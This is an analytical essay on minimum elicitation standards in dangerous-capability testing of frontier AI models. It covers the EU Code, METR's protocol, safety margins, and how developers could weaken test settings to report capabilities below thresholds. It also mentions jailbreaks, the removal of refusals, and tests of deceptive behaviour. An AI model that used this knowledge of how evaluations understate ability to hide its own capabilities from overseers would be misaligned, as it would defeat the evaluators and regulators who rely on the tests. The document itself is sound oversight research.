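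*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on tests that a computer can score. The network includes nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance builds on AI 800-2, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which calls elicitation "performance optimisation".

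The network warns against improving prompts and settings on the same tasks that produce the final score. Testers who do this may find settings that happen to suit those tasks and overstate the model's ability. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | A few tasks, such as 2 to 5 | Trying things by hand and reading the model's responses |
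| Tuning | 70% to 80% of the tasks | Comparing prompts, parameters and other elicitation choices |
| Evaluation | 20% to 30% of the tasks | Producing the reported score after tuning has ended |

Splitting a small benchmark this way makes the final score less certain. A benchmark with 40 tasks might be split into 4 for exploration, 28 for tuning and 8 for the reported evaluation. If a model succeeds on half of such tasks, its score on 8 random ones has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. With a very large benchmark, testers could tune on a much smaller share.

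The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also draws three principles for test design from NIST AI 800-2: comparability, external validity and cost control. Comparability requires scoring every model the same way, but the network allows different prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The network asks testers to record which settings they tried and discarded, why they chose the final ones, and whether safeguards were on.

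None of this specifies when a tester should stop. The network also excludes agent tests from its scope, although it expects many of its practices to apply to them. For scaffolds and other questions specific to agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and METR's example protocol. Scaffolds and token budgets had some of their largest effects in agent tests, so a regulator who adopted only the network's guidance would have little to enforce in the tests where the choice of settings matters most.

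METR's procedure is only partly suited to deciding whether to publish a model's weights or offer the model through a monitored interface. It aims to measure what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work. People who download a model can keep working on it for years after testing ends, so a score from this procedure needs an additional allowance before it can support publishing the weights. METR argues that even if nobody can steal or fine-tune a model behind a monitored interface, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve. A developer therefore cannot skip the procedure just because its users have no access to the weights.

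### Matching the attacker

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the EU Code discussed earlier, measures elicitation against what other people could do. In Appendix 3.2, developers commit to matching their elicitation to that of misuse actors and to the expected context of use. The relevant actors are those in the developer's own risk scenarios. The context of use includes any AI system into which the developer plans to build the model or is considering building it. The developer must also take into account other systems that already run similar models, unless it does not know of them or can rule out a similar use. For example, if an earlier coding model runs inside a popular agent program, its successor needs a test with equivalent software.

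The Code gives no numbers for the attackers whom elicitation should match, but its provisions on protecting model weights define "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. A regulator could similarly require a team of comparable size, skill and budget to try to elicit the dangerous capability. Inspectors could then check staff lists and invoices, although they would still have to judge whether the team was as skilled as the attackers.

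The choice of attacker changes the task considerably, as Anthropic's current thresholds show. One concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to produce known types of chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns new weapons, for which Anthropic imagines a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Novices can download scaffolds and retrained models that experts have published, so their own skill does not limit the elicitation available to them. Testing against the less skilled attacker may therefore take more work than it first appears.

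With open weights, the relevant attackers include people who will use the model years later with methods that do not yet exist. OpenAI's simulated adversary for gpt-oss nearly matched a well-funded attacker at the time of release, but could not represent later attackers. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if it released the weights of models above its threshold, passing the required red-teaming might be difficult or impossible, because fine-tuning might easily remove the safeguards.

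When a model is offered through a monitored interface, attackers could be ordinary users or people who steal the model. A tester who considers only what users can do might leave the refusals in place, skip fine-tuning and limit the number of attempts, since an account that made too many suspicious requests would be banned. This is a mistake if the test is supposed to measure the model's underlying ability, because the developer would count the safeguards twice, once as the reason for a low score and again as the reason why the remaining danger is acceptable.

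Anthropic avoided this problem in 2023 by first testing the model's ability, while trying to keep refusals from hiding it, and then separately testing whether experts could cause harm with the safeguards on. Samwald and colleagues similarly say that signatories must report how the risks of the fully elicited model compare with the risks once safety and security measures are in place. The developer then still gets credit for monitoring, and a reviewer can see how much of the safety argument depends on it.

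### Matching the state of the art

In Appendix 3.2, signatories commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation, which may include adapting the inference budget, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. As part of this commitment, they must at least match attackers and the context of use. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risks.

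Because of this distinction, companies cannot lower the standard just by agreeing on a weak method. If every provider tested with a single attempt and a basic scaffold, that might become best practice, but published research could still show that the method fell short of the state of the art. The standard also rises without a new law when better methods are published. In July 2026, OpenAI showed that keeping a model's private reasoning and condensing its earlier work could nearly triple its score on ARC-AGI-3. After that, a tester who discarded the reasoning in a similar long task would have needed a good explanation.

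Regulators would still find the standard hard to apply, because there is no agreed list of state-of-the-art techniques and some of the best may be unpublished. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge that there is no clear boundary for how much elicitation is enough. Key performance indicators could have created one by setting measurable targets, but the chairs of the drafting groups had already left them out of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. The chairs strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

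Companies' reports from 2025 show that practice varied widely. The Future of Life Institute compared them with Appendix 3.2 in November of that year:

| Developer and model | Elicitation that the developer reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tools, agent harnesses and a helpful-only version in biological and chemical tests; prompts revised after studying failures; context resets and automatic summaries in cyber tests |
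| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts (pass@12) in cyber tests; repeated runs in tests of AI self-improvement; helpful-only versions, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Between 10 and 50 attempts in cyber tests; 50 retries in tests of deceptive behaviour; scaffolds with step-by-step reasoning and reflection |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | No mention of elicitation |

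A model with a 5% chance of solving a cyber task on each independent try would solve it 46% of the time within OpenAI's 12 attempts, but 92% of the time within Google DeepMind's maximum of 50. Both companies could claim to follow accepted practice. For tests of machine-learning research, Google DeepMind reported budgets of 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Each adds up to about 32 hours, but longer runs suit a model that improves steadily, while shorter runs suit one that needs several fresh starts. OpenAI did not specify which custom models, scaffolds and prompts it used in each evaluation, so readers could not check any particular result against the standard.

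These reports describe what companies did for certain models and do not bind them to do the same for the next one. The European Commission describes the voluntary Code as a tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, and companies may show compliance in other ways. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for information and model recalls, begin on 2 August 2026.

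Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited a model's abilities. If they rely on a method to comply, they must also record why they consider it state of the art and provide that explanation on request. An official with enough expertise could compare the explanation with current research, but not with methods that other developers keep secret.

This standard works better for models served through a monitored interface than for open-weight models. When a better elicitation technique appears, the developer of a monitored model can retest it and add safeguards or withdraw it if the new score is worrying. A developer who has published the weights has no such remedy, even if the original tests used the best methods available at release.

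### A required result

A rule can also leave the method open and require evidence that the elicitation worked. One example is the reference run in METR's guidelines. If other teams have established roughly what GPT-4 can do on a set of tasks, a new team that gets a much lower score from it has probably set something up badly. METR planned to publish a number for this comparison after a full trial, but the guidelines require only that the score meet reasonable expectations.

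A good reference score shows that the tasks, tools and scoring work for the older model, but it is weaker evidence that the setup suits the new one. For example, a scaffold that deletes a model's private reasoning would not harm an older model that has none, but could severely weaken a newer one. METR also requires that the new model be no worse than earlier generations at basic skills such as following instructions and using tools. This would catch a badly prepared agent, but a much stronger model could meet the requirement while still performing far below its own limit.

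Testers who follow METR's guidelines must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The declaration covers only known approaches that would predictably help a great deal. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week.

Testers who have hardly looked for improvements could honestly declare that they know of none. The declaration becomes useful when they must first search thoroughly, as METR's procedure requires. METR also suggests checking the declaration afterwards, by asking another team to try to raise the score and by comparing later performance with the first team's predictions. If the second team quickly doubles the success rate with a standard technique, the declaration was probably false or careless.

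Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than the combined participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report such weaknesses. To apply the same idea to elicitation, a developer could pay independent teams to try to beat its official score and treat the test as inadequate whenever they beat it by a wide margin.

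With open weights, the public performs a similar check for free, but the developer can no longer restrict or review the use of weights that people have already downloaded. With a monitored interface, the developer can still act on the results. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, set out what the company would do if it learned that it had under-elicited a deployed model that could pass the evaluations for the next level. It would stop offering the model to new customers and review existing uses for serious risks.

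### Checking, cost and lifespan

The designs that are easiest to check tend to reveal the least about whether testers found the dangerous ability.

| Design | Who can check it | Main cost | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed input | Anyone with the run logs and invoices | Computation, with little extra staff time | Quickly for a number of tokens; more slowly for a budget tied to wages |
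| Required procedure | A technical reviewer who can read transcripts and judge why runs failed | Staff time to study and repair failures | Slowly for the steps; with each generation of models for the required tools |
| Matching the attacker | Specialists in the particular danger, who may need secret information | Expert staff and fine-tuning, up to millions of dollars for a well-funded attacker | Whenever attackers gain new tools |
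| Matching the state of the art | Researchers who follow the field closely | New scaffolds and repeated tests as methods improve | The wording lasts, but a finished test may be out of date within months |
| Required result | A second team that can run the test again | Little for a reference run; a great deal for a serious attempt to beat the score | When the reference tasks leak or someone publishes a better technique |

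Combining methods can make up for some of these weaknesses. METR pairs a numerical token budget with a procedure and a declaration, so a reviewer can easily check the budget even if others may dispute the list of failure causes. The EU Code combines standards based on attackers, the context of use and the state of the art, all of which require judgement. Its most specific guidance on testing suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. Neither METR's numbers nor the Code's are an agreed industry-wide minimum for elicitation.

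### The cost objection and safety margins

Strong elicitation is expensive even when the model is clearly harmless. METR designed its example protocol for a small team with about a month and a budget of a few million dollars. Spending that much to test a model that cannot write a working program would reveal almost nothing about how dangerous it is. A small developer might not be able to afford it, and the experts could spend their time on more capable models.

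Developers can test in stages. In 2023 Anthropic suggested starting with a test as simple as multiple choice for certain risks, and running more thorough tests only if the model did well. The EU Code also allows lighter evaluations during development, such as automated tests, which need not meet the elicitation standard in Appendix 3. Signatories must still complete the full assessment before they place a model on the market, but they can reuse earlier work that still applies.

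Staged testing relies on a less intensive screening test to identify the models that need the full evaluation. METR would like screening tests to have an approximately known relationship to the full evaluation, but this relationship can change sharply between models or settings. For example, a screening test that left gpt-oss's refusals in place would have missed most of what the retrained version could do on questions about biological threats.

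Testers can save money more safely by using fewer tasks and fewer repeated runs than by leaving out basic elicitation. Removing refusals and supplying a good scaffold are worthwhile even in a screening test, because a very capable model may look harmless if it refuses tasks or lacks a good scaffold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open research question whether versions of an evaluation that use less compute count as good practice.

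A safety margin allows for abilities that a weaker test missed. If *s* is the measured score, *m* the margin and *T* the capability threshold, the developer treats the model as below the threshold only when *s* + *m* < *T*. The margin must be at least as large as the elicitation gap, so weaker tests need larger margins. When making decisions, signatories to the EU Code must include a margin that accounts for under-elicitation, later improvements in ability and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The Code doesn't prescribe a size for the margin, but signatories must describe the margins they used when they report to the AI Office.

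METR's scoring system shows how such a margin could work. METR sorts tasks into levels, each containing tasks four times as long as those in the level below. It adds up the success rates at every level to get a total *L*, then converts this into a time horizon in hours:

*H* = 4^*L* / 60

A model that solves 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks on the first five levels, and none above, has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. Adding a margin of one level multiplies the horizon by four, to 6.8 hours. The larger token budget in AISI's cyber tests increased the horizon about sevenfold, which suggests that one level would be too small a margin for a test with a tight token budget, although AISI calculated its horizons differently.

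Anthropic expressed its margin in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in training methods. In 2023 it aimed for its warnings to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. It planned to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If a model was just below the warning level at one test, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the level where Anthropic expected danger.

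Anthropic intended this sixfold margin to let training continue safely during the evaluations. It could also absorb a little under-elicitation. UK AISI cites a range of gains from elicitation, the lowest equal to a fivefold increase in training computation. If testers missed a gain of that size, it would use up most of the margin before any further training took place.

The cost objection is strongest for models far below any threshold. As a very cautious limit, METR suggested that a model with a measured time horizon of less than one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a fourfold increase in scale. Exempting models below this limit has little practical value for frontier models today. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, made with a different method, was 11.3 hours. The exemption may still spare developers of small models an expensive test.

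Testing effort should increase when a model's results are close to a threshold. METR's example protocol applies this to random variation in the results. If a developer wants to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold, but the confidence interval after one run of each task includes the threshold, it must run all the tasks again. It repeats this until the whole interval is below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or treats the model as having crossed it. More runs will not reveal an ability that a poor scaffold hides, so developers should also improve elicitation near a threshold.

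The size of the margin also depends on when the developer can next correct a mistake. If the model stays behind a monitored interface and nobody steals the weights, the margin only has to cover improvements in elicitation until the next round of tests, perhaps three months later. If the weights are released openly, it has to cover any improvement that anyone may make after the release.

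## The argument that a minimum can be circumvented

A minimum elicitation level governs part of a test, but the decision about safeguards depends on the score from the whole test. The argument that a developer can exploit this difference has four premises:

1. The score depends on several test settings.
2. The minimum binds only some of those settings.
3. The developer controls the others and gains from a low score.
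4. The overseer (a regulator or anyone else who relies on the result) cannot see or undo the change.

If all four premises are true, a developer can comply with the minimum and still report a score below the capability threshold for a model that belongs above it. The premises show that developers have an opportunity and a motive to do this, but not that any developer has done it. The argument fails if a regulator makes any one premise false.

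Let *x* be the settings the rule fixes, *y* the settings it leaves open, and *T* the capability threshold. The score is *s(x, y)*, and the developer chooses *y*. The rule withstands every offsetting change only if any model that could reach *T* under some choice of *y* also reaches it under the choice that gives the lowest score. Hardly any rule meets this standard, because a developer could in principle supply no tools at all. In practice, the protection depends on how far the developer can weaken the open settings before someone notices and objects.

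### An invented example

In this invented example, a rule requires ten attempts per task and treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 50% of the tasks within those attempts. With its full set of tools, the model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt. By the pass@*k* formula, it solves about 65% of the tasks within ten attempts, so the rule treats it as dangerous.

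The developer now removes one tool, and the chance of success per attempt falls to 4%. The model still gets its ten attempts, so the test complies with the rule, but the score drops to about 34%.

| Tools | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 10% | 10 | 65% |
| One removed | 4% | 10 | 34% |
| One removed | 4% | 17 | 50% |
| One removed | 4% | 26 | 65% |

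It would take about 26 attempts to restore the original result. An overseer could require that many only after learning how much the missing tool mattered, and it would then be simpler to require the tool.

Circumvention is easiest for models just above a threshold. Any change that pushes this model's chance of success per attempt below 6.7% puts it below the threshold. A much stronger model, with a 50% chance, would have to fall to the same 6.7%, and a reviewer is more likely to notice a drop that large.

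Extra attempts may also fail to make up for a missing tool. The figures in the table are for a case where removing the tool makes every task equally harder. Suppose instead that 60% of the tasks are impossible without the tool and the rest don't need it. The average chance of success per attempt is again 4%, but the model solves only 26% of the tasks in ten attempts and can never solve more than 40% however many attempts it gets. An overseer who sees only the 4% average cannot tell these two cases apart. The results for each task would help, since a large group of tasks with no successes suggests that something is missing.

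### What the rule leaves open

The experiments on budgets, scaffolds and scoring strongly support the first premise. Some settings, however, make no difference, such as gpt-oss's refusals in the cyber tests, so an overseer needs to know which settings matter for the danger being tested.

Whether the second premise is true depends on how the regulator sets the minimum. If the minimum is only a number of attempts, the developer can still choose almost every other setting. METR's procedure also covers the scaffold, the tools and the repair of common failures. The EU Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which in principle covers every setting, so a developer who wanted a low score would have to interpret the standard loosely.

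Company policies can be just as open to interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one framework that lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model. The framework does not explain why these efforts would match those of an attacker, and it received 50% on that criterion. A company could do a little of each and truthfully report using every method on its list.

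Laws that single out powerful AI models by the computation used to train them have a similar weakness, which Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer could stay below this limit by training a smaller model and letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than is most efficient usually saves about 99% of the training computation. A model trained with 10^24 operations, well below the EU's limit, could then roughly match one trained with 10^26, but would cost much more to run.

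They describe potential loopholes but do not claim that anyone has used them. They also warn that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. They propose counting the neglected inputs towards the limit. For instance, they recommended that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation.

A regulator could try to compensate for a missing tool by requiring extra attempts. But the number needed would differ between models and tasks, and if a task is impossible without the tool, no number of attempts is enough. Requiring the tool itself is more reliable. Each additional requirement leaves the developer less room to circumvent the minimum, although it also makes the rule longer and quicker to go out of date.

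### What a developer gains from a low score

The third premise concerns both developers' control over testing and their motives. Developers have almost complete control when they test their own models, and they keep much of it when outsiders do the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

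Developers have a motive to circumvent a minimum because a high score may oblige them to build safeguards, delay a launch or turn away customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this a structural conflict of interest, because companies that compete on capability and speed also judge when their own systems are too risky to release. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early so that it launches on time.

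Developers also gain from showing that their models are capable. This weakens their motive to understate dangerous capabilities, especially where customers pay for the same skill that creates the danger. Programming and hacking overlap heavily, so a company that advertises a model as excellent at programming but reports that it is very poor at hacking will be asked to explain the difference. The effect is weaker for biological weapons, since few customers choose a model for its knowledge of how to make them. A company can also use its best scaffold on the benchmarks it advertises and a basic one on tests for danger.

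Companies have reported unwelcome results. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, writes that the companies used to say their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI then all acknowledged that their most powerful models might have such capabilities and could help extremists make weapons. They said they had responded by filtering the models' output and protecting the weights from theft.

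This is good evidence that developers do not always seek the lowest score they can get. But the admission did the four companies little harm, because they could keep selling their models with safeguards in place. A threshold that required them to stop development would give them a stronger motive to seek a low score. Developers may also be able to change the consequences of a high score. Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some insiders just before it had to meet it, and presumes that Anthropic could not have met the earlier version.

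Reputation is another restraint, but its strength depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards would cost a developer $20 million and that exposure would cost it $200 million in fines and lost business. Cheating is profitable, on average, only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. Releasing a model raises that chance, because millions of users may discover abilities that the test missed. Anyone accusing the developer would still have to show that it weakened the test on purpose, since honest testers also miss abilities.

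Companies in other industries have taken such risks with their reputations. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists smartphones with software that raises performance during common benchmarks, and diesel cars that ran more cleanly during emissions tests. Those companies changed how their products behaved during the test, whereas an AI developer who makes an offsetting change can leave the model alone and weaken the test.

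No research paper appears to document an AI developer deliberately making an offsetting change to get around a minimum. Ordinary under-elicitation is better documented. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes tests in which models lacked important tools, gave up too early or lost marks for formatting. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic obtained 0.21 from its Claude 3.6 Sonnet, while METR had previously obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman acknowledges having chosen bad examples because public information does not allow a systematic study.

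Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The difference shows how much ability a developer could hide by limiting the number of attempts. But Google DeepMind made the correction itself, and a company trying to conceal the ability would have had little reason to publish a less favourable result. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an overview of such tests, found the companies' elicitation quite basic, which a lack of effort would explain at least as well as a plan to deceive.

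Many restrictions also have honest reasons. A tester may cut off the internet so that an agent cannot attack real computers or look up the answers, and may limit the number of runs to save money. A company may keep its best elicitation techniques secret from competitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the legal and reputational risks that outside testing creates for developers and the staff time it takes up.

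These reasons count against assuming bad faith, but they do not make the score more accurate. A model tested without internet access will do just as badly whether the restriction is meant to protect security or to hide an ability. The tester can sometimes provide a sealed copy of the relevant websites instead. Otherwise, the developer should disclose the restriction and add a safety margin.

### Neglect without a wish for a low score

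A minimum for one setting can lead a developer to weaken the others, even if the developer would be happy with any score. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how this happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks.

In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of *n* tasks, written *t* = (*t₁*, ..., *tₙ*), at a personal cost *C(t)*. The employer receives the benefit *B(t)* but sees only imperfect measurements *x*. The wage is *αᵀx* + *β*, where *α* sets the reward for each measurement and *β* is the fixed part. If the worker's cost depends only on total effort, a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be. The best contract may even be a fixed wage.

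Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of such pay expected these teachers to spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Likewise, factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces but let quality fall and neglect the machines.

An evaluation team with a fixed budget faces a similar choice. With 100 million tokens for each task, it could run two attempts of 50 million tokens or ten attempts of 10 million. A rule that requires ten attempts pushes the team towards the shorter runs, even though AISI's cyber tests showed that longer runs can solve additional tasks. Ten shorter attempts might still be better than two longer ones, but the team would choose them to comply with the rule either way.

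The comparison is imperfect because Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker only wants to save effort, while a developer who circumvents a minimum has an interest in producing a bad result. The comparison also holds only if the settings compete for the same money or staff time. ARC Prize's results suggest that a good scaffold can save enough tokens to allow further attempts, in which case work on one setting helps the other.

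In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer that cannot measure the work itself can forbid distractions. A regulator could similarly forbid testers to disable tools that the product will have. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. In evaluations, one team would run the required attempts, while a separate team with a fixed fee and no stake in the launch would look for the best scaffold and prompts. However, the second team would still need detailed knowledge of the AI model, which the developer's own staff are most likely to have.

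### What the overseer can see and undo

The fourth premise is currently true for most outside readers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Regulators and hired evaluators may see more, depending on their access.

An overseer who sees a change cannot always reverse it. In the invented example, a regulator might learn from the records that a tool was missing but have no right to rerun the test. It could still apply a conservative safety margin, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends. A margin of 17 percentage points would be just enough to bring the model tested without the tool back to the danger line. But a developer who knew the margin in advance could weaken the test slightly more and keep the model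 below the line. The margin should therefore be larger when the overseer cannot check the settings.

Another approach makes the developer responsible for showing that its elicitation was good enough. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, unless publication would itself be dangerous. Independent experts would review the justifications, and development could not continue if they were inadequate. The developer in the invented example would then have to explain why its tools were sufficient, and a reviewer could ask about the missing tool. To hide the change, the developer would have to make a false statement instead of just not mentioning it.

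The proposal would be hard to apply strictly, because Barnett and Thiergart themselves think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified. A regulator who insisted on convincing justifications might have to stop development of most advanced models, but accepting weaker ones would give developers back some of their freedom.

Audits can go further if the overseer will pay for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. Auditors take more on trust at the lower levels, while at the highest they aim to be confident enough to rule out deception as well as error. The terms of access matter too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that exit clauses could let developers withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it could also keep the most worrying results from anyone who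 relies on the published report. Requiring every withdrawal to be announced would at least warn the overseer.

### Hard cases

A developer circumvents a minimum elicitation level when its test formally meets the minimum but uses a setting chosen to lower the score, and that setting lowers the score below what the relevant users or attackers could reach. If the setting has this effect but the developer did not intend to lower the score, this is under-elicitation. If the developer tries to lower the score but the setting makes no difference, the result is still usable, although the attempt is a reason to distrust the developer's other tests.

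| Case | Ordinary reason | Sign of circumvention | What a low score is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper scaffold | A limited budget, or a wish to compare models on equal terms | The developer used a better scaffold for its product or its advertising | Little, unless the better scaffold would have made no difference |
| Older model version | Testing takes weeks, and training continues in the meantime | The developer knew the newer version was much stronger but reported the old score for it | Evidence about the old version only |
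| Safeguards left on | A wish to test the product that users will receive | The developer presents refusals as a lack of ability | Evidence about the protected product, but not about the underlying model |
| Tools added only after release | The tools were not ready | The developer held back finished tools until the test was over | Evidence only until the tools arrive |
| Tight deadline | A launch date chosen for commercial reasons | Managers refused more time after testers warned that the result was too low | Little, if more time would probably have raised it |

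An older version of a model may score higher than the finished product, and reveal more of the model's ability, if the developer added refusals late in training. The tested version's age matters less than whether it is at least as capable at the dangerous task as the version that people will use or steal.

When a model is tested with safeguards, the classification of the test depends on what the developer claims. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends testing a model both with and without them. A developer that reports only the result with safeguards leaves out information, but it does not misrepresent the model if it describes the test accurately.

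Tools added after release are harder to judge, because the original test may have been accurate when it was run. Kovařík and colleagues mention a similar case in which HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them months after a software update. HP had programmed the delay, which made the change harder to detect. For an AI model, dated plans or finished software would be good evidence that the developer expected to add the tools. Whatever the developer intended, it should test the model again when it adds them.

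Cutting testing short to meet a deadline often falls between neglect and circumvention. A manager may know that three more weeks would probably raise the score but refuse to allow them because a competitor is about to launch. The manager wants the early launch and accepts the low score as a side effect. This is under-elicitation under the definition used here, but it is worse than an honest mistake because the developer knew the result was unreliable.

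If a setting has probably hidden a dangerous ability, regulators can require a new test or a larger margin before they determine whether the developer intended to hide it. Intent matters for penalties and for how closely regulators should examine the developer's other results.

### Whether a weak minimum can be worse than none

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show mathematically how a safety requirement can reduce safety even if everyone obeys it. In the simplest version of their model, one company creates a general-purpose AI system and raises its safety to *β₀*. A second company then adapts the system for a particular use and raises its safety further, to *β₁*. The two companies share revenue of *rβ₁*, of which the first receives a fraction *δ*. Their payoffs are:

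First company: *δrβ₁* − *c₀β₀*²

Second company: (1 − *δ*)*rβ₁* − *c₁*(*β₁* − *β₀*)²

Because of the squares, each further improvement in safety costs more than the last. The constants *c₀* and *c₁* set how expensive safety is for each company. A regulator may impose a minimum level of safety on either company or both, with penalties strict enough that neither will break the rule. Either company can abandon the project, in which case both get nothing.

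With *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal to 1 and an even split of revenue, their formulas give these results:

| Minimum | Safety after first company | Final safety | First company's payoff | Second company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38, second company only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49, second company only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the first company and 1.00 for the second | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

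Without a minimum, the first company pays for some safety because the second will build on it and both will earn more. If the regulator requires a final safety level of 0.49, the first company can spend nothing on safety and leave the second to meet the requirement alone. The second company still makes a tiny profit, so it complies, but it has no reason to exceed the minimum. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the final level of safety. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 cannot make the product less safe than it would be without regulation.

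Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form in which both companies receive some of the revenue, there is a minimum for the second company, below the level it would have reached anyway, that makes the product less safe. When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both companies, each can rely on the other to do its part, and both may earn more than they would without regulation.

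The closest parallel in elicitation is a minimum that applies only to companies that build products on someone else's model. The original developer might then do less elicitation and leave the work to those companies, and the final testing could be weaker than it would have been without the minimum. Requirements for both the developer and the product companies would guard against this.

The result applies less well to a single developer that tests its own model. Laufer and colleagues' model requires two companies, one of which cuts back because it can rely on the other. A developer that already runs 50 attempts has no such reason to cut back to 10 when a rule sets a minimum of 10. It might do so if compliance protected it from criticism or legal liability, but their model does not include that mechanism.

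Their model also assumes that greater safety increases revenue and that the minimum applies to safety itself. A minimum elicitation level instead applies to the effort behind a measurement, and a developer may earn more when that measurement is wrong. The theorem therefore does not show that minimum elicitation levels backfire in general, but it gives regulators a reason to check what developers already do before setting a minimum, and to watch whether testing gets weaker where the rule does not apply.

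## Access for outside evaluators and the rules on it

A developer that hires an outside evaluator no longer controls the test but still supplies the model. Even with excellent prompts and a strong scaffold, the evaluator may get a low score because the developer provided an old version or allowed too few requests per minute. A rule that requires outside testing with strong elicitation can fail unless it also covers access, meaning everything the developer lets an evaluator use, see and know.

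*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model covers which version evaluators test, whether its safeguards are on, whether evaluators can see its reasoning or work with its weights, and the rate limits on how quickly they can send requests.

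### How limited access lowers a score

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so evaluators may receive a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. If the model improves in its last weeks of training, the evaluators' score was measured on a weaker model than the one users will get. Giving evaluators more time can make this worse, because if the release date is fixed, they have to start earlier, with an older version. They can reduce the problem by building their scaffold around the early checkpoint and running the final tests on the finished model, provided the developer gives them both.

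Safeguards can lower a model's score in several ways. The model may refuse a request because it was trained to, a separate filter (a classifier) may block the question or the answer, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may forbid the subject. A helpful-only version removes only the trained refusals. If the developer leaves the classifiers on, they can still block questions and answers. An evaluator who can't see the system prompt may also be unable to tell whether the model was told to avoid a subject or knows nothing about it.

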